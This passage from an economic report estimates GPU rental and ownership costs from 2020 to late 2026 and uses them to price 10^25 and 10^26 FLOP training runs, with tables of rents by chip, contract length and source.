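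Supply tightened at the same time. Contract prices for the main types of computer memory were on course to reach four to five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised prices by more than the memory had cost them. Some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected an adequate return. AI companies also kept the chips they were already renting. Some renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed extensions to 2028.

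By March 2026 it was hard to rent H100s at all. SemiAnalysis looked for clusters of 64 H100s or H200s and found that half of the providers it asked were sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. The firm expected rents to keep rising, partly because providers order more hardware when they see prices rise, which further tightens the supply of servers.

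The composite index did not reflect the rebound, slipping from $2.84 to $2.80 while contract prices rose by more than a third. Posted on-demand prices had been well above contract prices, so contract prices could rise a long way before providers needed to raise their posted ones. On-demand H100s were sold out in February, March and April, so a developer without a contract could hardly find chips even though posted prices made the market look calm.

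Silicon Data's figures suggest a smaller and more uneven rise over half a year than SemiAnalysis found in contracts. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, apparently from 2026, Li, the company's chief executive, said on-demand neocloud prices for the A100, H100 and B200 had all risen 15 to 20% since January, after falling the year before. The *Silicon Index* guide shows the H100 rising 10% between December and January and barely moving in March, when the B200 rose 24%. In June, Hou still saw no "dramatic swings" and described prices as rising modestly, with chips scarce, though the B200's jump in March doesn't fit that description well.

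Prices kept rising in the middle of the year. Amazon raised the price of Capacity Blocks, its reservations of chips for a set period, by 20% for its most powerful Nvidia servers. ARPU, a business newsletter, took this as evidence against the view that the industry had overbuilt, since a surplus should have lowered rents. A new entrant would need this kind of reservation for a single training run, so the increase would directly raise the cost of that run.

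By autumn, rental prices for the newest chips had risen the most. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, more than 2.5 times the SemiAnalysis index value from the spring. The two figures come from different methods, which may explain part of the gap. The H100 had no comparable rise; its October transaction price of $2.74 was close to the composite index in March.

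This changed which chip was cheaper for training. If a B200 does the work of about 2.25 H100s, as the benchmarks and peak speeds suggest, its spring price of $3.68 was equivalent to $1.64 per H100-hour, and its November price was equivalent to $4.23. The B200 was the better buy for a training run in the spring, but by November an H100 at about $2.74 cost about a third less for the same work. B200 customers presumably wanted it for something other than training. According to SemiAnalysis, large mixture-of-experts models run best on the newest systems, while H100s can offer the best value for training.

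### Short leases and long contracts

The length of a rental contract can affect the price as much as the type of chip. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to compare data-centre companies' revenue per megawatt of power that their equipment can draw. CoreWeave earned about $40 million per megawatt per year on contracts of three to six months. Contracts of five years or more brought in between a quarter and just under half as much.

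These amounts can be converted into approximate hourly rents. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 chips, or 480 chips per megawatt. If customers pay for every chip all year, that is 4.2 million GPU-hours per megawatt per year.

| Contract | Commitment | Revenue per megawatt-year | Approximate rent per GB300-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, short contracts | 3 to 6 months | about $40 million | $9.50 |
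| SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (HSBC's estimate) | 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22–50 million | $5.20–11.90 |
| IREN, recent contracts | 3 years | over $20 million | over $4.80 |
| IREN with Nvidia | 5 years | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.40 |
| Nscale, average | 5 years or more | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
| IREN with Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

The hourly figures are rough, because some of the data centres contain other chips and the companies may not measure megawatts the same way. Still, the $9.50 for short contracts is close to the $9.52 that EconoTimes reported for the B200, which makes both figures somewhat more credible.

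In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that customers desperate to secure chips were sometimes paying more for a long contract than the current on-demand rate. The report drew on Silicon Data's forward curve, which estimates future on-demand prices. This is compatible with the prices of the cheapest five-year contracts if those contracts date from before the shortage, which seems likely, and new customers had to pay more.

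The short-term price is usually the right one for estimating the cost of a single training run, because a developer who wants to train one model needs the chips for about three months. A large AI company with a five-year contract may pay half as much per hour or less, but it has to find other uses for the chips in the remaining 57 months.

### The price cuts of late 2026

In November 2026 the market began to ease. The clearest case was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also rents out AI computing. According to a SemiAnalysis report cited in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, SpaceX had cut its rates for small Blackwell clusters from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, a reduction of 20 to 35%. SpaceX plans to install more Nvidia chips in 2027, so it is under pressure to fill its existing capacity quickly.

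According to the same report, Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to other customers for delivery in early 2027 at around $5 an hour. That was 23% below the $6.53 market price that Ornn reported at the time. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has confirmed this. Musk said shortly beforehand that Anthropic would probably keep renting from SpaceX and might want another ten gigawatts.

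Larger cuts appeared in multi-year contracts, but the evidence is thin. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by The Information, quotes an unnamed executive at a company that runs AI models for others. The executive said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% in recent weeks. Eugene Cheah, the chief executive of Featherless AI, said he had just agreed leases of three to five years on two types of Blackwell chip at up to 20% below the average October price.

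The broader measures fell less. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, according to Trading Center, which cites an Investing.com article. Ornn's on-demand B200 price fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, then recovered slightly. Liquid Compute's tracked B300 price fell about 7%, from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). These figures support a market-wide fall of around 10% reasonably well, but the 30 to 40% figure rests on one anonymous buyer who may have been describing an unusually good deal.

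There were other signs of weaker demand. NOWnews reports that at a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some AI companies were also trying to find others to take over capacity they had already agreed to rent.

Part of the extra supply came from a US rule change on 16 November, when the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies rent advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. Data centre operators in the region had to look for other customers, and Freedom Bunker quotes a Goldman Sachs specialist who saw an unusually large number of used B300 systems come up for sale and described a temporary glut. In China, the rule pushed rents up instead. One reseller said B300 rents there had risen nearly 10% since mid-November, and another had none left to sell or rent. If the rule is the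 main cause of the November fall, rents outside China could recover once other customers take up the displaced capacity.

### The dispute over the cuts and large clusters

Analysts disagree on whether SpaceX's cut shows that demand is weakening. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), a Vietnamese report, cites New Street Research's view that SpaceX merely brought small customers' prices close to the rates Anthropic and Google already had. The cut applied to spot quotes for small, short-term clusters, so it is weak evidence about long-term contracts. Even after the cut, SpaceX was asking more for small Blackwell clusters than the $7.19 Liquid Compute reported for the B300.

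The H200 lease is also small compared with Anthropic's total business with SpaceX. At $5 an hour, 50,000 chips would bring in about $2.2 billion a year. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX are due to reach $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the agreed capacity, so the lease is worth about 6% of the total. Losing it would be little evidence that the largest AI companies need less computing. But SpaceX's asking price, 23% below the current market, suggests that it expected H200 rents to be lower in 2027, or at least didn't want to risk leaving the chips idle.

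Musk gave a different account on 28 November. He said that rents were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, so SpaceX's average was going up (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). As a seller, Musk has an interest in saying this, and there is no public index of large-cluster rents to check it against. But the claim is plausible, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, on a fast network and free at the same time, whereas many small, separate groups of chips can serve a chatbot's users.

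Before the cut, however, SpaceX charged its small customers $15 or more an hour and its largest customers less. This discount may reflect the commitments Anthropic and Google made, which were much larger than an ordinary customer's. A developer who wanted 16,500 chips for only three months might get no such discount and could well pay extra.

If Musk is right, the two legal thresholds fall in different parts of the market. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,750 H100s or 1,650 B200s, which is below his dividing line, while a 10^26 run needs ten times as many, which is well above it. The late-2026 cuts may therefore have made the smaller run cheaper while the larger one became more expensive. If so, multiplying the cost of a 10^25 run by ten would underestimate the cost of a 10^26 run. But a 10^25 run also needs a fast network, and Musk said that prices were falling for work in which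 the network matters less, so even the smaller run may not get the full benefit of the cuts.

### Figures that conflict

Silicon Data reportedly put the B200 at just under $5 an hour in January 2026, while Ornn put it at $2.31 in early March. A fall in the market can't explain the difference, because Silicon Data's B200 index was flat in January and rose 24% in March. SemiAnalysis put the price at $3.68 in about April. The choice of index could change the estimated cost of a B200 run in early 2026 by a factor of two.

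Late November prices for the B300 also differ widely. EconoTimes gave an implied price of $10.85 and Liquid Compute gave $7.19, though both reported a recent fall of 6 or 7%. Percentage changes within a single index are more reliable than comparisons between indices, which include different sellers and assume different lease lengths.

The strangest gap is between the H100, which rented for $2.74 an hour on the neocloud transaction index in October, and the H200, which Ornn priced at $6.53 in November. The H200's larger memory makes it more useful for running big models, but it does arithmetic no faster, so developers would seem to have little reason to pay 2.4 times as much to train on it. H100 rents rose in late November, but the weekly gain probably didn't close the gap. More likely, the H100 figure includes older, cheaper deals, while the H200 figure reflects what buyers paid for scarce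 capacity at short notice. If so, a developer who needed thousands of H100s immediately might have had to pay well over $2.74 an hour for each.

### Rents by date and type

Prices of the same type are the safest to compare over time. The Amazon list prices are unconfirmed, and the SpaceX prices are asking prices, which may differ from what customers paid.

| Date | Chip | Price per GPU-hour | Type of price | Source |
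|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | V100 | about $3.06 | On-demand list price | Amazon, unconfirmed |
| Late 2020 | A100 | about $4.10 | On-demand list price | Amazon, unconfirmed |
| 2023 | H100 | about $12.29 | On-demand list price | Amazon, unconfirmed |
| 2023 | H100 | $4.70 to over $8 | Market price during the shortage | Latent Space |
| Second half of 2023 | H100 | $2.65–3.30 | One-year contract, survey | SemiAnalysis |
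| October 2025 | H100 | $1.70 | One-year contract, survey | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100 | $2.35 | One-year contract, survey | SemiAnalysis |
| Early 2026 | B200 | $14 | Amazon spot price | SemiAnalysis |
| About April 2026 | B200 | $3.68 | Composite index | SemiAnalysis |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | Neocloud transaction index | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised price | EconoTimes |
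| October 2026 | B300 | $7.72 | Hourly rental, Liquid Compute | Freedom Bunker |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | $7.19 | Hourly rental, Liquid Compute | Freedom Bunker |
| Before 25 November 2026 | B200, B300 | $15–15.50 | SpaceX spot quote, small clusters | CafeF |
| From about 25 November 2026 | B200, B300 | $10–12 | SpaceX spot quote, small clusters | CafeF |
| Late November 2026 | H200 | $6.53 | Transaction price, Ornn | Sen |
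| Delivery in early 2027 | H200 | about $5 | SpaceX asking price, large cluster | Sen |
| 28 November 2026 | B200 | $9.52 | Implied rental price | EconoTimes |
| 28 November 2026 | B300 | $10.85 | Implied rental price | EconoTimes |

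## What a GPU-hour costs an owner: accounting models

A company that owns its chips pays no hourly rent, so the cost of a training run depends on how much of the hardware's purchase price is charged to it. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, far less than the roughly $800 million price of the hardware, because OpenAI could keep using the chips afterwards.

### The model step by step

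Cottier and colleagues build up the cost of a run from four components:

- **Chip price.** They take the earliest price they can find, such as $15,000 for an A100 in 2020.
- **Server and network.** Nvidia's eight-chip servers sold for 1.54 to 1.69 times the price of the eight chips alone, so they multiply the chip price by 1.64 where they lack a figure for that chip. The network between servers takes about 19% of a cluster's cost, which means multiplying again by 1.23.
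- **Loss of value.** Hardware loses value as better chips come out. They assume a fall of 28% a year, in line with past improvements in computing speed per dollar.
- **Energy.** They multiply the chip-hours by the power drawn, with an allowance for cooling, and by the average industrial electricity price.

The run is responsible for the value the chips lose while it is using them:

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

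A year has 8,760 hours. The 0.32 is slightly more than 28% because the formula applies the initial rate of loss to the whole run.

This method can reproduce the GPT-4 figures. With its server and network, an A100 cost about $30,600 in 2020, and 25,000 of them would have cost $770 million. By May 2022, roughly when training began, each was worth about $17,400, so an hour of use cost 64 cents. The unofficial figures for GPT-4 imply about 57 million A100-hours, or $36 million for hardware. Electricity adds a few million dollars, for a total close to $40 million.

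The choice of depreciation rate has little effect in this model. With faster depreciation, the run uses up a larger share of the chips' value, but the chips are worth less when it starts. When Cottier and colleagues tried rates at both ends of the plausible range, their estimates changed by only 10 to 15%. Chip prices and chip-hours are much less certain, and the researchers consider their estimates for runs on GPUs accurate only to within a factor of three or four.

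### Why rental-based estimates are higher

Cottier and colleagues' rental-based estimates are, on average, about double their ownership-based ones. They think the rental-based estimates overstate the cost for most frontier developers, who own their hardware or have private deals with a cloud company. Their default rental price is the one for a three-year commitment, because the quotes they requested from providers were often well below the list price.

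But the ownership method also leaves out interest, the building, maintenance, data-centre staff and the cost of hours when the chips stand idle. A cloud company's rental price has to cover all of these and include a profit.

Two models allow a rough check of the rental and ownership methods. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, its 2022 attempt to replicate GPT-3, implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with a rental estimate of $1.5 million and an ownership estimate of $700,000. The final run of BLOOM, a model from an international research project, accounted for about $1.2 million of the budget, compared with a rental estimate of $2 million and an ownership estimate of $800,000 to $900,000. The ownership estimate was too low both times, so an owner's full cost probably lies between the two estimates.

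Both methods give nearly the same growth rate. Cottier and colleagues' summary of their study gives estimates for up to 45 frontier models, those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The paper's main sample has 41. The ownership cost of these runs grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. This growth reflects developers' decisions to train ever larger models and doesn't imply that a run of fixed size became more expensive.

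If the trend had continued, the most expensive run would have reached about $740 million by July 2026 and $1 billion by early 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database in July 2026 was roughly $400 million, only about ten times the estimate for GPT-4. Growth may have slowed, or the database may be missing the largest runs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training time of several of their largest models.

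### Published estimates for named models

The most widely quoted figures come from the previous year's edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Stanford HAI worked with Epoch AI on these estimates, using rental prices. Dividing each estimate by the model's training compute makes the figures comparable.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Ownership estimate | Rental estimate | Cost per 10^25 FLOP |
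|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | $79 million | $19–38 million |
| Gemini Ultra | about 5 × 10^25 | $30 million | $192 million | $6–38 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | – | $170 million | $45 million |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | $490 million | $490 million | $10 million |

The $170 million figure for Llama looks too high. Divided by the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta disclosed, it comes to $5.51 per H100-hour, while one-year contracts in the second quarter of 2024 cost about $2.35 per hour. At that price, the run would have cost $72 million, or $19 million per 10^25 FLOP.

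OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has indicated that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which is above both estimates in the table. He may have been counting more than the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4's whole development, including experiments, cost $90 million, excluding staff costs.

Grok 3, from February 2025, is the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI estimates that its successor, Grok 4, used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, at a cost of $490 million. For Grok 4, multiplying the hours by a rent of about $2 per hour gives a total that agrees with the sum of depreciation and electricity.

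Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes the cost $98 million per 10^26 FLOP. That seems optimistic, because doing that much computation in 246 million GPU-hours would take 57% of the H100's peak BF16 throughput. The Llama 3.1 405B training run reached 35%, and Nvidia's own benchmark reached about 54%. xAI may have used FP8 for part of the work, or the estimate of either compute or GPU-hours may be wrong. Both estimates rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. At the same hourly cost and the usual 8.1 million GPU-hours per 10^25 FLOP, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million.

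Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, from the cluster instead of the FLOP count. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The geometric midpoint of each range gives about 185 million GPU-hours and $390 million. That is consistent with the estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) of about $500 million for the final runs of all the released models that OpenAI trained with its 2024 computing budget.

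### An hourly cost for the H100 and the GB300

The missing costs of ownership can be added to the calculation:

hourly cost = (purchase price × recovery factor + yearly running cost) ÷ hours in use per year

The recovery factor is the share of the purchase price that the owner must earn each year to recover the price with interest over the chip's life. It equals r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the cost of capital and n is the life in years. The estimates below assume an 8% cost of capital, which gives a factor of 0.388 for a three-year life and 0.216 for a six-year life. They also assume that chips are in use for 90% of the year, or 7,884 hours.

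Epoch AI puts the purchase price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Multiplying the 2025 price by Cottier and colleagues' factors for server and network costs gives $52,400. Other evidence on server costs suggests both higher and lower totals. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives about $450,000 for an eight-chip H200 server, or $56,000 per chip before networking. One cost breakdown of an H100 server implies a server factor of 1.4 instead of 1.64, which would lower the total to $45,000.

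A GB300 costs about $42,000, based on Epoch AI's statement that its inflation-adjusted price is 5.5 times that of the P100, a 2016 Nvidia chip. The old server factors probably don't suit a chip that Nvidia sells in racks of 72, so the total here comes from data-centre budgets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of each gigawatt of server power at $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for buildings and other equipment. At 480 GB300s per megawatt, the hardware costs $62,500 per chip.

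Running cost covers electricity, repairs, staff and space. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts operating expenses at $0.9 billion a year for a one-gigawatt site. Spreading the $14 billion for buildings over their longer life adds about $1.8 billion a year. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. Its running cost is therefore around $3,900 a year, or 49 cents per hour in use, of which electricity is about 11 cents.

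| | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | $26,000 | $42,000 |
| With server and network | $52,400 | $62,500 |
| Running cost per year | $3,900 | $5,700 |
| Cost per hour in use, three-year life | $3.07 | $3.79 |
| Cost per hour in use, six-year life | $1.93 | $2.43 |
| 10^25 FLOP run, three-year life | $25 million | $8–14 million |
| 10^25 FLOP run, six-year life | $16 million | $5–9 million |

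The GB300 range is 2.0 million GPU-hours, the minimum from Nvidia's 8-bit benchmark, to 3.6 million, the figure assumed for a B200 in BF16.

Idle time matters more than the cost of capital. Raising the cost of capital from 8% to 12% adds 6 to 9% to the H100's hourly cost, but an owner who keeps the chips busy for only 60% of the year pays 50% more per hour of use.

Epoch AI's own model of a one-gigawatt site with GB200s gives similar results. The site costs $8.5 billion a year. That is about $2.25 per chip-hour at 90% use, assuming a GB200 needs as much power as a GB300. The yearly cost rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

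### How long a chip lasts

The hourly cost of owning an H100 is 59% higher if it is depreciated over three years instead of six, and the right period is disputed. The big cloud companies have chosen long lives for their accounts. The Economist, quoted in the blog post *Depreciation* (2025), reports that Microsoft raised the assumed life of its servers from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Amazon and Oracle went from five years to six in 2024, and Meta from five to five and a half in January 2025. Amazon then returned to five years for some of its equipment, which it expected to reduce its 2025 operating profit by $700 million, or about 1%.

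Critics think these depreciation lives are too long. The short-seller Jim Chanos argued that if Meta's AI chips last only two to three years, most of its profits are "materially overstated". The Economist calculated that three-year depreciation would take $780 billion off the combined market value of the five companies, and two-year depreciation would take off $1.6 trillion.

Their main reason is the pace of new releases, since the chips may work for much longer. Nvidia now aims to release a new AI chip every year. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked in 2025 that once Blackwell was shipping in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away" (the H100 is a Hopper chip). *Depreciation* compares AI chips with bitcoin-mining machines, which companies wrote off over five years although more efficient machines made them uneconomic after about 16 months. A chip becomes uneconomic when it earns less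 than the cost of the electricity it uses.

Rental prices have so far supported the longer lives. Even after Blackwell shipped in volume, one-year H100 contracts rose to $2.35 an hour in March 2026, nearly five times the running cost estimated above, and some customers extended their H100 leases to 2028. Rents for the 2020 A100 were rising too. *Depreciation* calculates, using prices from a newspaper column, that a B200 bought for about $50,000 would take two years to earn back its price at $2.80 an hour, the lowest rent for that chip in autumn 2025. At the $9.52 reported in late November 2026, it would take about seven months.

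This evidence comes from a period of chip shortage, and a surplus could shorten the chips' economic life again. Five to six years now looks more realistic than three for the H100, but it's too early to say the same of Blackwell.

Averaging a chip's cost over its whole life can also understate the cost of a run on new chips, which developers usually use to train their largest models. At the rate Cottier and colleagues use, a chip loses 28% of its purchase price in the first year and less than 6% in the sixth. A developer that trains on the newest chips and later uses them to serve customers should therefore charge the training run more per hour than the lifetime average.

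### Google and Amazon

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), and Amazon designs Trainium. Both companies buy the chips from manufacturing partners, so they pay the production cost plus the partner's margin, which is typically lower than Nvidia's. Cottier and colleagues estimated that an H100 costs about $5,300 to make, roughly a fifth of its selling price. They put TPUs at about $5,000 each, midway between an estimate of their manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU. This low chip cost is why their ownership estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Google trained on TPUs, is so far below their rental estimate.

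Epoch AI's 2026 comparison shows the same advantage. Relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times as much peak speed per dollar and Google's TPU v6e 5.9 times. Google therefore pays about $4,400 for the peak speed that an H100 buyer gets for $26,000. Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times as much per dollar when its especially fast 4-bit arithmetic is counted, but about 1.6 times in the 8- and 16-bit formats that developers mostly use for training.

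The $4,400 covers only the chips, so whether Google can already complete a 10^25 FLOP run for under $10 million depends mostly on the cost of its other hardware. Suppose that TPUs achieve the same 35% utilisation as Llama 3.1 405B's H100s and need as much power for the same speed. If servers and networking cost Google the same multiple of the chip price as in Cottier and colleagues' model, the hardware costs $8,900 in total per H100-equivalent. The run would then cost $6.0 million assuming a six-year hardware life, or $7.5 million assuming three years.

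But a cheaper chip doesn't make memory, processors and cables cheaper. If Google paid as much for these as an H100 owner does, about $26,400 per H100, the run would cost $10.8 million with hardware costs spread over six years, or $16.3 million over three. The run would cost $10 million if total hardware spending were about $27,000 per H100-equivalent over six years, or $15,000 over three.

Google probably spends less than $27,000, because it builds much of its own equipment, while the $26,400 an H100 owner pays for server and network includes Nvidia's markup on both. Cottier and colleagues' estimate for Gemini Ultra implied about $6 million per 10^25 FLOP in 2023, although it left out buildings and interest and could be wrong by a factor of five. Google's own cost is therefore likely to be below $10 million already, at least with a six-year hardware life. Lower utilisation would raise it.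 At 25%, the cheaper hardware assumption gives $8.3 million over six years and $10.5 million over three.

Only Google can get TPUs at this cost. Epoch AI warns that procurement prices make TPUs look cheaper than they are for outside customers, who rent them and also pay Google's margin. The prices also exclude the cost of designing the chips.

### The gap between owning and renting

An owner's cost depends mainly on the hardware's purchase price, while rents change with demand, so a gap between the two can appear or disappear within months. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4 was the same whether it used depreciation plus electricity or a rent of about $2 an hour. In October 2025, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost an average of $1.70 an hour, less than the $1.93 an hour that a new one would have cost its owner over six years.

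By late November 2026 this had reversed for newer chips, which cost more to rent than to own. One tracker's rental price for the B300 was $7.19 an hour, about three times the hourly cost of owning the closely related GB300 over six years. A 10^25 FLOP run using 3.6 million GPU-hours would cost $26 million at that rental price and about $9 million at that ownership cost.

An owner can't rent out chips while using them to train a model. Using 3.6 million GPU-hours in-house means giving up as much as $26 million in revenue, which is the run's real cost to a company that could have found customers for those hours. In October 2025, the same reasoning gave a lower cost for anyone who already owned H100s, because the purchase price was already spent and renting out the hours needed for a 10^25 FLOP run would have brought in only $14 million.

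Market rent overstates the income that the largest owners give up by training on their own chips. A company that suddenly offered 100,000 chips for three months would have to accept a lower price and find a customer able to use them. Some of those chips might otherwise have stood idle, and training on those costs little more than the electricity.

The difference between an owner's cost and the cloud price would have mattered under SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, which measured a run's cost by average cloud prices. A 10^26 FLOP run on an owner's H100s costs about $156 million at $1.93 an hour, but it would have counted as $138 million at the October 2025 contract price. On GB300s in late 2026, a run that cost its owner less than $90 million could have counted as $260 million and met the $100 million condition.

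## The cost of each run, year by year

A 10^25 FLOP run on rented chips would have cost about $110 million at the end of 2020 and $14 million in October 2025. In November 2026 it cost between $18 million and $34 million at typical advertised prices, depending on the chip and the type of rental. These figures use different types of rental price, which accounts for part of the apparent fall since 2020.

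The 2020 figure uses the unofficial account of GPT-4, which implies 26 to 29 million A100-hours per 10^25 FLOP. At Amazon's list price of about $4.10 an hour, those hours cost $107 million to $119 million. An H100 run takes only 8.1 million hours, but at Amazon's 2023 list price of about $12.29 an hour, it still cost about $100 million. The same run cost $14 million at the October 2025 one-year contract price of $1.70 an hour, and $19 million at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35.

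The research firm AIMultiple publishes median advertised prices across dozens of cloud providers. Narahari (2026), in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, reports its August 2026 median of $3.38 an hour for an on-demand H100, which makes the run cost $27 million. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives November medians of $3.92 for on-demand H100s and $3.26 for reserved ones, which make the run cost $32 million and $26 million.

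| Date | Chip | Rent per GPU-hour | Renter, 10^25 | Renter, 10^26 | Owner, 10^25 | Owner, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | V100 | $3.06, list | $340 million | $3.4 billion | – | – |
| Late 2020 | A100 | $4.10, list | $110 million | $1.1 billion | $31–49 million | $310–490 million |
| 2022 | A100 | about $1.40, three-year commitment | $38 million | $380 million | $19 million | $190 million |
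| 2023 | H100 | $12.29, list | $100 million | $1.0 billion | $17–28 million | $170–280 million |
| Second half of 2023 | H100 | $2.98, one-year contract | $24 million | $240 million | $17–28 million | $170–280 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | H100 | $2.00, one-year contract | $16 million | $160 million | $17–27 million | $170–270 million |
| October 2025 | H100 | $1.70, one-year contract | $14 million | $140 million | $16–25 million | $160–250 million |
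| Early March 2026 | B200 | $2.31, spot index | $8 million | $83 million | $9–14 million | $90–140 million |
| March 2026 | H100 | $2.35, one-year contract | $19 million | $190 million | $16–25 million | $160–250 million |
| August 2026 | H100 | $3.38, on-demand median | $27 million | $270 million | $16–25 million | $160–250 million |
| August 2026 | B200 | $6.22, on-demand median | $22 million | $220 million | $9–14 million | $90–140 million |
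| November 2026 | H100 | $3.92, on-demand median | $32 million | $320 million | $16–25 million | $160–250 million |
| November 2026 | B200 | $7.99, on-demand median | $29 million | $290 million | $9–14 million | $90–140 million |
| November 2026 | B300 | $5.02, reserved median | $18 million | $180 million | $9–14 million | $90–140 million |

The costs in the 10^26 columns are ten times those in the 10^25 columns, with no premium added for a large cluster. The late-2020 row is the best guide to 2021, when the A100 was still Nvidia's newest data-centre chip. The 2022 row is based on the rental and ownership estimates for GPT-4, divided by the model's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

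In the other rows, the lower estimate of the owner's cost assumes that the hardware lasts six years, and the higher estimate assumes three. The A100 estimate assumes that the chip costs 57% as much to run as an H100, because it draws 57% as much power. The Blackwell estimates use the GB300's hardware cost and 3.6 million hours. The 2026 H100 estimates use the 2025 hardware price.

The largest buyers probably pay less than these owner's costs. Patel and Nishball put a typical hyperscaler's cost for an eight-chip H100 server at $250,000 in 2025, including networking and storage. That is about $31,000 per chip, compared with the $52,400 the table assumes. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* gives hyperscalers' hourly costs in July 2026 as $1.17 for an H100 and $1.73 for a B200. At those rates, a 10^25 run would cost $9.5 million on H100s and $6.2 million on B200s.

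### List prices and contract prices

The cost in the H100 rows falls from $100 million to $14 million in two years, a factor of seven, mostly because the first figure uses a list price and the second a contract price. In the second half of 2023, the list price was already about four times the one-year contract price. Contract prices then fell by a factor of only 1.75.

Some list prices have hardly fallen. The listings Sarı collected in November 2026 include an H200 at $13.78 an hour on Microsoft Azure and another at $2.09 from Beam, a small provider. If a 10^25 FLOP run took the same 8.1 million hours as on H100s, it would cost $112 million at Azure's price and $17 million at Beam's. The consultancy IntuitionLabs found a similar gap in September, with hyperscalers charging $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour on demand and smaller providers $1.99 to $6.79, though it doesn't name the chips.

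SemiAnalysis's H100 price history allows a fairer comparison because it tracks one-year contracts and on-demand rentals separately. The costs below use the midpoint wherever the firm gives a range.

| Period | 10^25 FLOP, one-year contract | 10^25 FLOP, on demand |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $25 million | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $24 million | – |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $19 million | $32 million |
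| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $16 million | $24 million |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $16 million | $22 million |
| October 2025 | $14 million | $21 million |
| January 2026 | $14 million | $21 million |
| March 2026 | $19 million | Sold out |
| April 2026 | $19 million | Sold out |

At contract prices, the cost of a run fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, or about 21% a year. By April 2026 it had returned to its April 2024 level.

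Even the contract figures are too low for a developer who wants to train only one model. Renting 3,750 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour each costs $77 million, and a 90-day run uses about a quarter of that. The usual 25% prepayment would be $19 million, as much as the run itself. The developer would have to find other uses for the chips after the run or sublet them, which SemiAnalysis says some renters do. Spreading the run over the whole year would need only about 925 chips and leave none idle, but the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

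### Better chips and lower rents

At committed prices, which are closer to one another than list prices are, the run cost $38 million on A100s in 2022, $25 million on H100s in early 2023, and $14 million in October 2025, after H100 rents had fallen. As a rough split, the new chip cut the cost by about a third, and lower rents cut the remaining cost by 44%.

The H100's share of the fall in cost looks small because its higher rent offset much of its gain in speed. A run on H100s took 70% fewer GPU-hours than one on A100s, but each hour cost about twice as much. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, similarly found that for owners, the H100's improvement in performance per dollar over the A100 was poor because its price had risen so much. The split is approximate because the A100 price assumes a three-year commitment. A one-year price would have been higher, and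 using it would attribute more of the fall to the H100.

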